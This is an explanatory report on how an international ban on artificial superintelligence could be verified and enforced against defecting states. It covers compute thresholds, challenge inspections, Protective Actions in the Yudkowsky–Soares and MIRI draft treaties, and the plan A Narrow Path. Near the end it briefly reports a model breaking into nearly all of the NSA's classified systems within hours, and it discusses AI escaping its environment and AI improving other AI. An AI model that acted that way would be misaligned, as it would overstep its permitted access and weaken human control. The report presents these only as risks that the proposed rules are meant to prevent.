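# Enforcing an international ban on superintelligence against defecting states

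## What a ban would prohibit and how a state could break it

Under an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), states would agree that no one anywhere may build AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its advocates, mostly AI researchers and campaign groups, argue that no one knows how to control such a system and that a single failure could kill everyone. A treaty limiting warheads can still work despite a little cheating, but one successful violation might defeat the purpose of a ban on ASI, so the ban has to prevent development even in countries that never agreed to it.

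A common objection to a ban is that it restrains only the states that obey it. Those states would close their projects while a rival kept building autonomous AI in secret and ended up with either a commanding lead or a machine that nobody controls. Any serious proposal therefore needs an account of what happens to a defecting state, or defector, meaning a state that builds or helps to build banned AI, whether or not it has joined the ban. How good that account can be depends heavily on how hard such a project is to hide.

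### What a frontier AI project needs

A training run produces a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. For weeks or months, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs its tasks well. Anyone who obtains these numbers, called the model weights, can copy them like any other file. A training run needs specialized chips, a great deal of electricity, skilled researchers, and algorithms for turning data into a capable model.

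Outsiders have little hope of tracking researchers and algorithms, because a few hundred people fit into an ordinary office building and a new algorithm may fit on a page. Hardware is much easier to follow. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, describes a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines they require, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The data centers that house the chips use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images.

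Electricity use is a less reliable sign of a banned project than advanced chips, because smelters also draw a lot of power and a state can build its own generators. Advanced chips come from very few factories, so inspectors could in principle count them from the day of manufacture. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that others can find it, withhold it from a buyer and measure it. Inspectors could not tell from a chip count how the chips are used, since a banned project may use the same ones that run an ordinary chatbot.

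The usual measure of a project's size is its compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into it. Compute is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The draft treaties measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### Where proposals draw the line

One way to write a ban is to describe the forbidden system, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize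 today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. An international ban with such a definition would have a further problem, because nobody can test a system against the definition until somebody has built it, and by then it may be too late to stop it.

Most proposals for international agreements regulate the size of the training run, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model. The proposed thresholds vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10²¹ FLOP (from Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10²³ (Tolga Bilge), 10²⁴ (Robert Trager and others) and 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). A threshold can also restrict who may carry out larger runs rather than ban them outright. Bilge would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to exceed 2.5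 × 10²⁵.

The lowest and highest of these thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, so the choice of threshold largely determines how small an illegal project can be. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision usual in training. If a cluster sustains 40% of that, a hundred chips would pass 10²¹ FLOP in about seven hours but would need about eight years to pass 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips would pass 10²⁵ in a month. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large data centers if the threshold were high, but would have to look for machine rooms as well if it were low.

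Compute is only a proxy for danger, though. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, and researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and running. Algorithms also improve, so the same compute produces more capability each year. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Even then, a state with a better algorithm that no one else knew about could stay under the limit and still build the kind of system it is meant to prevent.

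Breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control, here means the time between a state's decision to break the ban and the point at which others can no longer stop it. A state that must first learn to make advanced chips would need years of conspicuous work, while one that already owns ten thousand of them and only has to switch them to a new task might need months. Nobody has firm figures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, lists as an open question how long an actor would take to produce chips domestically, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

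Breakout time may also be shrinking. MIRI's team notes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips but that this could change. Miotti thinks that within a few years the necessary resources could become too small to monitor. A state can also copy a model's weights to another site as soon as they exist, and destroying the data center would then no longer undo the work.

### Four kinds of defection

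In a **covert breach by a party**, a state that has joined the agreement declares its chips and admits inspectors to the declared sites but runs a hidden project elsewhere. Iraq similarly pursued a nuclear weapon in the 1980s while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other parties have the right to ask questions and demand access, but they have trouble knowing where to look.

**Open withdrawal.** Treaties commonly allow a member to leave after giving notice, and North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Withdrawal warns the other members, so detection matters less than a quick response. A state that gathered chips and trained researchers while it was a member would start its breakout from a strong position. Inspectors would also lose their right of entry just when other states most want them there.

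**A state that never joined** would not violate the agreement by building superintelligence. Inspectors would have no right to visit, so the parties would have to rely on national technical means, meaning their own satellites, signals interception and other intelligence tools. Miotti proposes that they respond to an attempt from outside the agreement with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Whether they may legally go further is a harder question for a state that never consented to the ban than for a member.

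**A state that shelters a private project.** The government builds nothing itself but lets a company or a wealthy group work on its soil, and it may deny knowing about the work. Private companies build most frontier AI today, so this form of defection matters more for AI than it ever did for nuclear weapons. The host may be unwilling to stop the project, which calls for pressure, or unable to, which calls for technical help.

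A state can also move from one category to another. Open withdrawal is perhaps most likely just after someone exposes a covert breach.

### Why a state would defect

The simplest motive for defecting is disbelief. A government that thinks the risk from superintelligence is small sees a ban as a large sacrifice for very little. President Donald Trump expressed this attitude at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when he said that the people who now warn of AI killing everyone are the same ones who had predicted death from global warming (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

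Other governments may take the danger seriously and still want the decisive military or economic advantage that superintelligence could bring. The country leading in AI has the most to give up. MIRI acknowledges that its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cede the US lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

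A state might also break the ban out of fear. Its government may prefer a world without ASI but build it anyway, because it suspects that others are cheating and would rather build it first. Threats of punishment do little to weaken this motive, since they leave the suspicion in place. Inspections can help because, as well as catching violations, they let honest states show one another that they are complying.

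Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and have drafted a treaty to go with it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the book, they reply that leaders who understood the threat would no longer have these motives to race, because no country could control what it built and its own people would die with everyone else. They suggest that people who expect defection are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to try at those odds, but they think the real odds are far worse and that building ASI amounts to suicide.

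If every leader accepted this, there would be little left to enforce. But governments would have to agree on an estimate of the risk, and informed people differ on it. A report by the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September 2026 of what Borenstein describes as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is closer to a 5% risk than to certain death. Nor does the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares draw with North Korea show that every state would refrain from building ASI. North Korea, they point out, built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies, because it knows that nobody wins a nuclear war. On their own account, however, ASI does its harm once someone builds it, so restraint after that point would come too late.

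Besides relying on understanding, the two call for monitoring, a plain warning from the major powers that they would treat any attempt at ASI as a threat to their own lives, and military force if a state continues despite the warning.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how the motives and the means of enforcement fit together. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a state gains G if it builds ASI and controls it, and loses L if it builds ASI and loses control. It puts the chance of losing control at p. Other states catch and stop the project with probability d, in which case the defector pays a penalty C. If holding back is worth zero, the state defects when

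(1 − d) × [(1 − p)G − pL] − dC > 0

The expression in square brackets is the project's value to this state if nobody stops it, and the last term is the expected penalty. Let G = 100, L = 1,000 and C = 50.

| Chance of losing control (p) | Chance that others stop it (d) | Value of defecting | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 14 | Defects |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | −11.6 | Holds back |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | −2.5 | Holds back |
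| 0.10 | 0 | −10 | Holds back |

At p = 0.02, an unstopped project is worth 78, and the state no longer defects once d reaches about 0.61. Once p passes about 0.09, an unstopped project has negative value, so the state never defects, even without enforcement. This is a simplified version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, and it gets stronger if the state counts its own destruction as a heavier loss. With L at 10,000, a hundred times the prize, the cutoff for p falls to about 0.01.

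Inspections and intelligence raise d by making it more likely that others find the project in time. Sanctions mainly raise C, though cutting off chips can also raise d by slowing the project, which gives others more time to act. Military strikes can raise both, because they may end the project and they also punish the state. None of these measures changes p or L, which depend on what the state believes and values, so only evidence and argument can change them.

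The formula also shows that punishment is a poor substitute for detection. At p = 0.02 and d = 0.5, a penalty of just over 78 is enough to deter. If d falls to 0.1, so that others would stop only one project in ten, the penalty has to exceed 702, about seven times the prize. A coalition that cannot find hidden projects would have to threaten a near-ruinous penalty, and a defector might doubt that the coalition would carry it out.

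The formula leaves out fear of a rival's cheating, because it sets the value of holding back at zero. Suppose the state sees a 40% chance that a rival will build ASI if the state does not do so first. It would lose 100 if the rival kept control of the ASI and 1,000 if the rival did not, and the chance of the rival losing control is again 2%. Holding back then carries an expected loss of 47.2, which a successful project of its own would prevent. At d = 0.7, where the state in the table held back, this state defects by a small margin. The cutoff for p also rises, from about 9% to about 19%, so a government that distrusts its rivals enough could build despite a one-in-seven chance of disaster. The formula also assumes that each state makes decisions as a single calculating actor, which few governments do.

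### Where a ban stands in December 2026

No treaty banning ASI is in force, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. The texts they have signed so far concern testing and oversight. The broadest is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on September 21. Its signatories are leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, puts the number of countries at 22. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China is on the Finnish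 list. On September 22, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

In November, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories affirmed a shared interest in building advanced AI and committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

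Miotti writes that leading AI scientists called for an outright ban in the fall of 2025, together with political figures as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada who want binding limits, up to a ban. The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8, 2026. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill.

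Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit ASI and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the corporate death penalty. The bill would also make it US policy to prevent ASI through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls.

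The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders intends to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

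## The draft treaty of Yudkowsky and Soares and its later revision

Advocates of a ban on ASI have already drafted a treaty, though governments may not be negotiating one. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both versions have fifteen articles and share most of their wording. The main change is to who runs the ban, and the articles on the use of force are almost the same.

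Yudkowsky and Soares offer their draft treaty as an illustration. They write that they are not policymakers and know little about international law, that a real ban would probably need several treaties, and that many of their numbers are guesses. The draft is still specific enough to show how the response to a suspected breach could escalate from a diplomatic question to an air strike.

Under Article I, each party must refrain from building ASI, prevent anyone on its territory from building it, and avoid activities that materially advance toward it. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, other parties' reasonable measures against ASI projects in non-party states. A nuclear-armed member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises less. It agrees not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. Yudkowsky and Soares want the stronger promise because they think the world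 could not survive a single breakout.

### The limits

Both versions of the treaty define ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Testing a finished system would come too late, so both versions limit training, chips and research.

| Activity | Rule in both versions |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reported in advance and monitored |
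| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research that advances AI toward ASI or undermines verification | Controlled or banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was already low when the drafts appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. The drafters set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, leaving some room for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. Many of these have publicly available weights, and no treaty could stop people from running them. However, a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would prevent large-scale retraining.

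The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than a hobbyist would normally spend. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore get away with a run that he should have reported, but a banned run would take impractically long. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk by one of the four MIRI authors, presented an earlier version with a limit of eight chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the limit may have to return to eight.

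Limits on compute would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, sixteen chips could do after four years what once took about 1,300. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. Both versions of the treaty therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips and manufacturing methods for them. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which no party may conduct, fund, teach or publish.

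Parties would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster above the limit, move it into a declared facility and register its chips. MIRI's own appendix suggests this is optimistic. MIRI expects governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but it allows two years to find those between 16 and 100. A state could therefore be in breach for many months without having hidden anything.

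### The presumption about intent

Under Article II, if a project breaks the training limits without authorization, the parties must assume that it aims at artificial superintelligence. A government caught with a large training run would therefore gain little by claiming, as it presumably would, that it was building something harmless, such as a translation system. MIRI's team kept this rule in the revised version.

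Article XII permits force only against activities aimed at ASI, and a large unauthorized training run is presumed to have that aim. An accuser therefore has to show only how large the run was and that nobody had authorized it, and does not have to prove what the foreign government intended, which satellite images cannot show. The same applies to a state that never joined the treaty. The international body can grant exceptions in advance, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, but neither version has a procedure for rebutting the presumption afterwards.

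Read literally, the presumption covers only the training limits. Hiding a thousand chips would violate the rules on clusters, but an accuser who could not tell what the chips were doing would need other evidence that a state was trying to build ASI. The presumption would also apply to training runs that the drafters consider probably harmless, because the ceiling is below the level at which they expect danger. For example, a state that trained an ordinary commercial model of 2025 without permission would count as seeking superintelligence.

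### From a suspicion to an inspection

A party might first suspect a violation because of a satellite image, an intercepted message, a gap in the register of chips or a report from someone inside the project. Under Article X, parties may not interfere with one another's national technical means, and they must protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

Suppose party A suspects that party B is running an undeclared data center. Articles X and XI provide for the following steps:

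1. A notifies B of its concern and informs the head of the international body and its executive council. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days.
2. If B's answer does not settle the matter, A may refer it to the council. The council shares what it knows and can ask its technical staff for documents, closed sessions and recommendations.
3. A may also request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection at short notice of a site that another party suspects. If the council approves, B must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
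4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend a Protective Action, the drafts' name for sabotage, seizure or military force used to stop a banned AI project.

If B uses all the time it has, inspectors reach the site six days after the first notice, plus the time the council takes to decide. The drafters adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a member ten days to answer a request for clarification. They hope the shorter timetable will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before using force.

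B keeps some protection against harassment and spying. Both A and B must approve the inspectors, whom the international body would choose from lists agreed with the parties. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit, and inspectors may share only information relevant to the treaty.

### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The third step depends on the council, which differs between the two versions. Yudkowsky and Soares would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with organs modeled on those of the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Its council would have fifteen seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold one, and the parties would elect the other ten for two-year terms with regional balance. Each member would have one vote, and the permanent members would have no veto,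 so a majority of eight could approve an inspection even of an American or Chinese data center.

MIRI's team replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would be the only initial members of its council, which could admit others later and would act by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself or an ally. It could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement, and the council could not call for sanctions without such a finding.

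In exchange, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services. The coalition's technical body would have to give both everything it learned, unfiltered. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing before it started, and be present for it, wherever it took place.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | MIRI's team, November 2025 |
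|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Main verifier | The new agency | The parties, above all the United States and China |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reported in advance; 30 days without a reply normally count as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; listed techniques only |
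| Restricted research | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier AI, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Only work that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| Chips | Tracked from the factory to a declared facility | The same, with possible limits on annual production and remote deactivation |
| Amendments | No party may object | The council decides by consensus |

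The list of permitted techniques would help inspectors detect banned research, because an unfamiliar method in the code of a monitored run would be evidence that someone had been developing new algorithms. The revised version's narrower research ban would make the agreement less burdensome, since work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities toward ASI.

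Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen the case for a smaller council, writing that a central agency requires a lot of trust and that states may suspect its most powerful members control it. They mention a narrow agreement between the United States and China as an alternative. MIRI's team adds that these two countries lead the world in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can change the rules faster when the technology changes.

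The revision is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but it weakens the escalation ladder (the ordered set of responses to a defector) in any case that involves one of them. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could fall back on its own intelligence, impose its own sanctions or use force, but it could not obtain a joint ruling first. Other countries would lose more. A third party could still request an inspection of an American site, but the United States would have a vote on the request and the third party would not.

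Taiwan's disputed legal status complicates both versions, since neither can work unless it covers the island's chip factories. The drafters propose an arrangement for AI similar to Taiwan's existing nuclear one. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

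### Protective Actions

The council can recommend a Protective Action, but Article XII also lets any party take one on its own, before any vote. The permitted means are cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities that directly serve the targeted project. The target may be a party, a non-party or a private group.

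The acting state needs "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends to, activities aimed at ASI that violate the limits, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Neither version defines credible evidence or names anyone who must examine it beforehand, so in practice the acting state decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

Before using force, the acting state should also try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The drafts make an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". But a large training run may finish within weeks, so a government could plausibly call almost any ASI project time-sensitive.

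Suppose a non-party starts an unauthorized run on 10,000 H100s. By MIRI's figures, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after little more than a day. The presumption would then apply, and any party with credible evidence of the run could decide that the matter was urgent, sabotage the data center the same night and explain itself later. The questions and deadlines of Article XI would not delay that party, because they apply to disputes between parties.

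Article XII also limits how a state may use force. The state must keep harm to civilians and essential services low "wherever practical", subject to the needs of the mission. It may not occupy territory permanently or use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. At the start of the action, or as soon as security allows, the state must publish a statement that explains the action's protective purpose, names the targeted activities and assets, and commits the state to stop once specified conditions are met.

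The action must end when the international body certifies that the banned work has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

In return, the parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. This promise is meant to keep a strike from escalating into a war, but it does not bind non-parties, which are among the most likely targets. A party under attack could also argue that the action was disproportionate, and would then no longer feel bound by the promise.

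The council reviews every Protective Action afterwards. If it decides that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, including by calling for sanctions. In the first version, the council also reports to a conference of all the parties. In the second, the United States and China would review a strike by consensus, so the two countries most capable of carrying one out could each block any finding against themselves.

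The drafters base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they read as covering action before an attack has happened. Many international lawyers dispute that reading. The drafters add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. On that view, Article XII tries to put conditions on unilateral strikes that frightened governments might carry out anyway, and does not create the danger of them.

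### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XV, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula that the drafters took from existing arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty also requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During those 12 months, the leaving state must help the other parties make sure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either place its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips under the control of the international body or make them permanently inoperable, with inspectors watching. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. After leaving, the state is still subject to Protective Actions, like any other non-party.

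Both versions include rules meant to prevent a state from joining, building up a chip industry with the other parties' approval, and then withdrawing and keeping it. This is also why both are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can supply a defector for much longer. Parties can normally sell chips to each other, but each sale of equipment needs approval, based partly on the risk that the buyer will withdraw. In the revised version, the council may also cap the world's annual production of AI chips so that no state can stockpile them before withdrawing.

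A state that left in order to build ASI would probably not hand over its chips first. The clause would still be useful, because a refusal during the notice period would violate the treaty while the state was still a party. The other parties would get an early warning and a clear breach to respond to. It is less certain that they could do anything about it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite North Korea, which kept building weapons after its withdrawal despite UN resolutions and sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft, including shutdown switches in US and Chinese data centers and a rule that parties keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate it.

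### Why the drafters write about force openly

Arms control treaties often leave the threat of force unspoken. In their notes to Article XII, Yudkowsky and Soares say their treaty could have done the same. They wrote the threat down because they regard deterrence as central to the treaty and think it works better when every government knows what to expect. An explicit article also let them limit the targets, aims and duration of any use of force, so that a state using it would have agreed rules to follow.

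In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a government that underestimates the others' resolve may press ahead and force them into a strike that a clear warning could have prevented. They accept that the defector could escalate a limited strike into a war, and they think saving humanity would justify even that.

MIRI's *Summary* of the revised agreement puts more weight on avoiding force. States that grasp the danger may attack a foreign ASI project whether or not a treaty exists. The agreement would give them alternatives to try first, including verification between distrustful rivals, a dispute procedure, sanctions, and an orderly way for dissatisfied members to leave.

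In the earlier arithmetic, an open threat raises the defector's estimates of the chance of being stopped and of the penalty. But the threat in the drafts is milder than the warning that Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to give. Article XII permits parties to take certain actions but does not oblige them to. MIRI confirms that Article I does not require parties to enforce the ban against non-parties either. A state strong enough to retaliate might reasonably doubt that any party would act against it.

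Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that leaders who expected to die from someone else's superintelligence would enforce the ban without being legally obliged to. That may be true, but enforcement would then depend on the same belief that was supposed to make most states comply. States that were only moderately worried might sign the treaty and still hesitate to bomb a data center.

The threat could also put states off joining. Under the treaty, they would gather their chips in a few declared places, which would make the chips easier to watch but also easier to destroy. Yudkowsky and Soares say this openly in the notes to their first draft, using Iran as the example. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an argument for concentrating chips,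 but a government deciding whether to sign might see it as a reason to scatter them. MIRI's team dropped the example from its notes on the subject but kept the reasoning.

### Weaknesses the drafters concede

The drafters do not expect to find all hidden chips. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to detect and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They worry more about covert state projects than about stray hardware. Scher imagines that the United States and China each divert some chips once they know that the international body is about to begin monitoring, and then set up secret projects with some of their top scientists.

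Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. The number of people to monitor is manageable, since MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could still go unnoticed.

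The drafters also worry that a treaty will come too late. Their system is designed to stop the training of new models, which is easier to detect than the misuse of existing ones. Scher points out that once AI can do most AI research itself, inspectors can no longer focus on a few thousand people and must find out what running models are working on. In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of ASI very much. That assessment soon became outdated, because by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading labs.

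Another weakness is that both versions let the world keep its AI chips, so that people can go on using existing AI. A state that decided to break out would therefore already own the hardware. MIRI's team estimates that if the parties scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. The team accepted the shorter breakout time because it expects that good verification and a firm will to enforce the ban will make up for it.

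MIRI's team also concedes that governments could abuse the means of enforcing the ban, since centralized chips and lists of researchers would be useful to an authoritarian state. It argues that the present course is worse, because a private company might build ASI and leave one to ten people in control of it. This comparison assumes that someone could control ASI, which the team doubts elsewhere.

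MIRI's team says that neither version has the political support it would need. The team outlines a gradual approach in which the United States and China would start with a joint declaration and early research on verification. They would then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems. In a third stage, they would negotiate binding limits while testing ways to verify them. The ban might then have to last for decades. The team admits that leaders could come to fear a rival's covert project more than the end of the agreement, and might then abandon the ban and build ASI themselves.

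## A Narrow Path and its international institutions

MIRI's team thinks a ban might have to last for decades. *A Narrow Path*, an older plan, sets a target of at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published it in October 2024, eleven months before Yudkowsky and Soares released their draft treaty. Miotti and his colleagues wanted countries to coordinate their response to the risk of extinction, because they saw dangers in one country imposing a solution on the rest. Their plan starts with governments policing their own companies, then adds international institutions to maintain the arrangement.

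### Three phases

In Phase 0, Safety, governments would outlaw the most dangerous kinds of AI, set up regulators to enforce the laws, and sign a treaty committing them to common rules. *A Narrow Path* claims that these measures, if executed correctly, should prevent anyone from building ASI for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would add institutions to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development by states or private groups. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would use the time to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build transformative AI and stay in control of it.

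A defector could start a banned project during Phase 0, while the controls still depended mainly on national regulators and a new treaty.

Holding back AI for twenty years would also get harder as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's team cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over the period. That trend is unlikely to continue so long, but even if the requirement only halved every two years, it would fall about a thousandfold. A project that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 10²¹, which a hundred H100s could do in a few hours. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this objection to restrictions in general. It argues that better algorithms will probably let people build ASI on widely accessible hardware in the long run, so it may be more feasible to channel AI's development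 than to restrict its capabilities.

The plan's supporters can answer that Phase 2 exists for this reason. The ban has to last only until researchers know how to build controllable AI, but nobody knows whether 20 years would be enough.

### What the plan prohibits

Phase 0 contains four main restrictions. Nobody may build or use AI that improves other AI, or AI that can escape the environment in which its developers run it. Developers must keep their systems bounded and predictable, and before deploying a system they must present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Larger models, defined largely by the compute used to train them, need a license.

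The first restriction is meant to prevent a runaway process in which each generation of AI designs a more capable successor faster than people can follow. One reader of the plan's online announcement objected that this rule added little protection beyond the other three, and that it would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that they had limited it to "found systems", their term for AI that a computer finds through mathematical optimization rather than code that people write. Most ordinary software would therefore be exempt. But training finds ChatGPT's weights in the same way, a point also raised in the discussion, so the rule would still cover nearly every useful AI system.

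The rule would also have greater drawbacks now than in 2024. Miotti complained in June 2026 that the leading companies were cutting humans out of AI development. A government that adopted the rule today would have to make those companies give up a method they already depend on, and a state that secretly kept using the method would gain a larger advantage over states that stopped.

Some existing models may already violate the second restriction. According to Miotti, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A model that can do this could plausibly also break out of the computers it runs on. The third restriction is just as demanding if regulators apply it strictly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that we understand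 perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models, so developers would struggle to guarantee that a model will never do something.

### Why outsiders would struggle to see a breach

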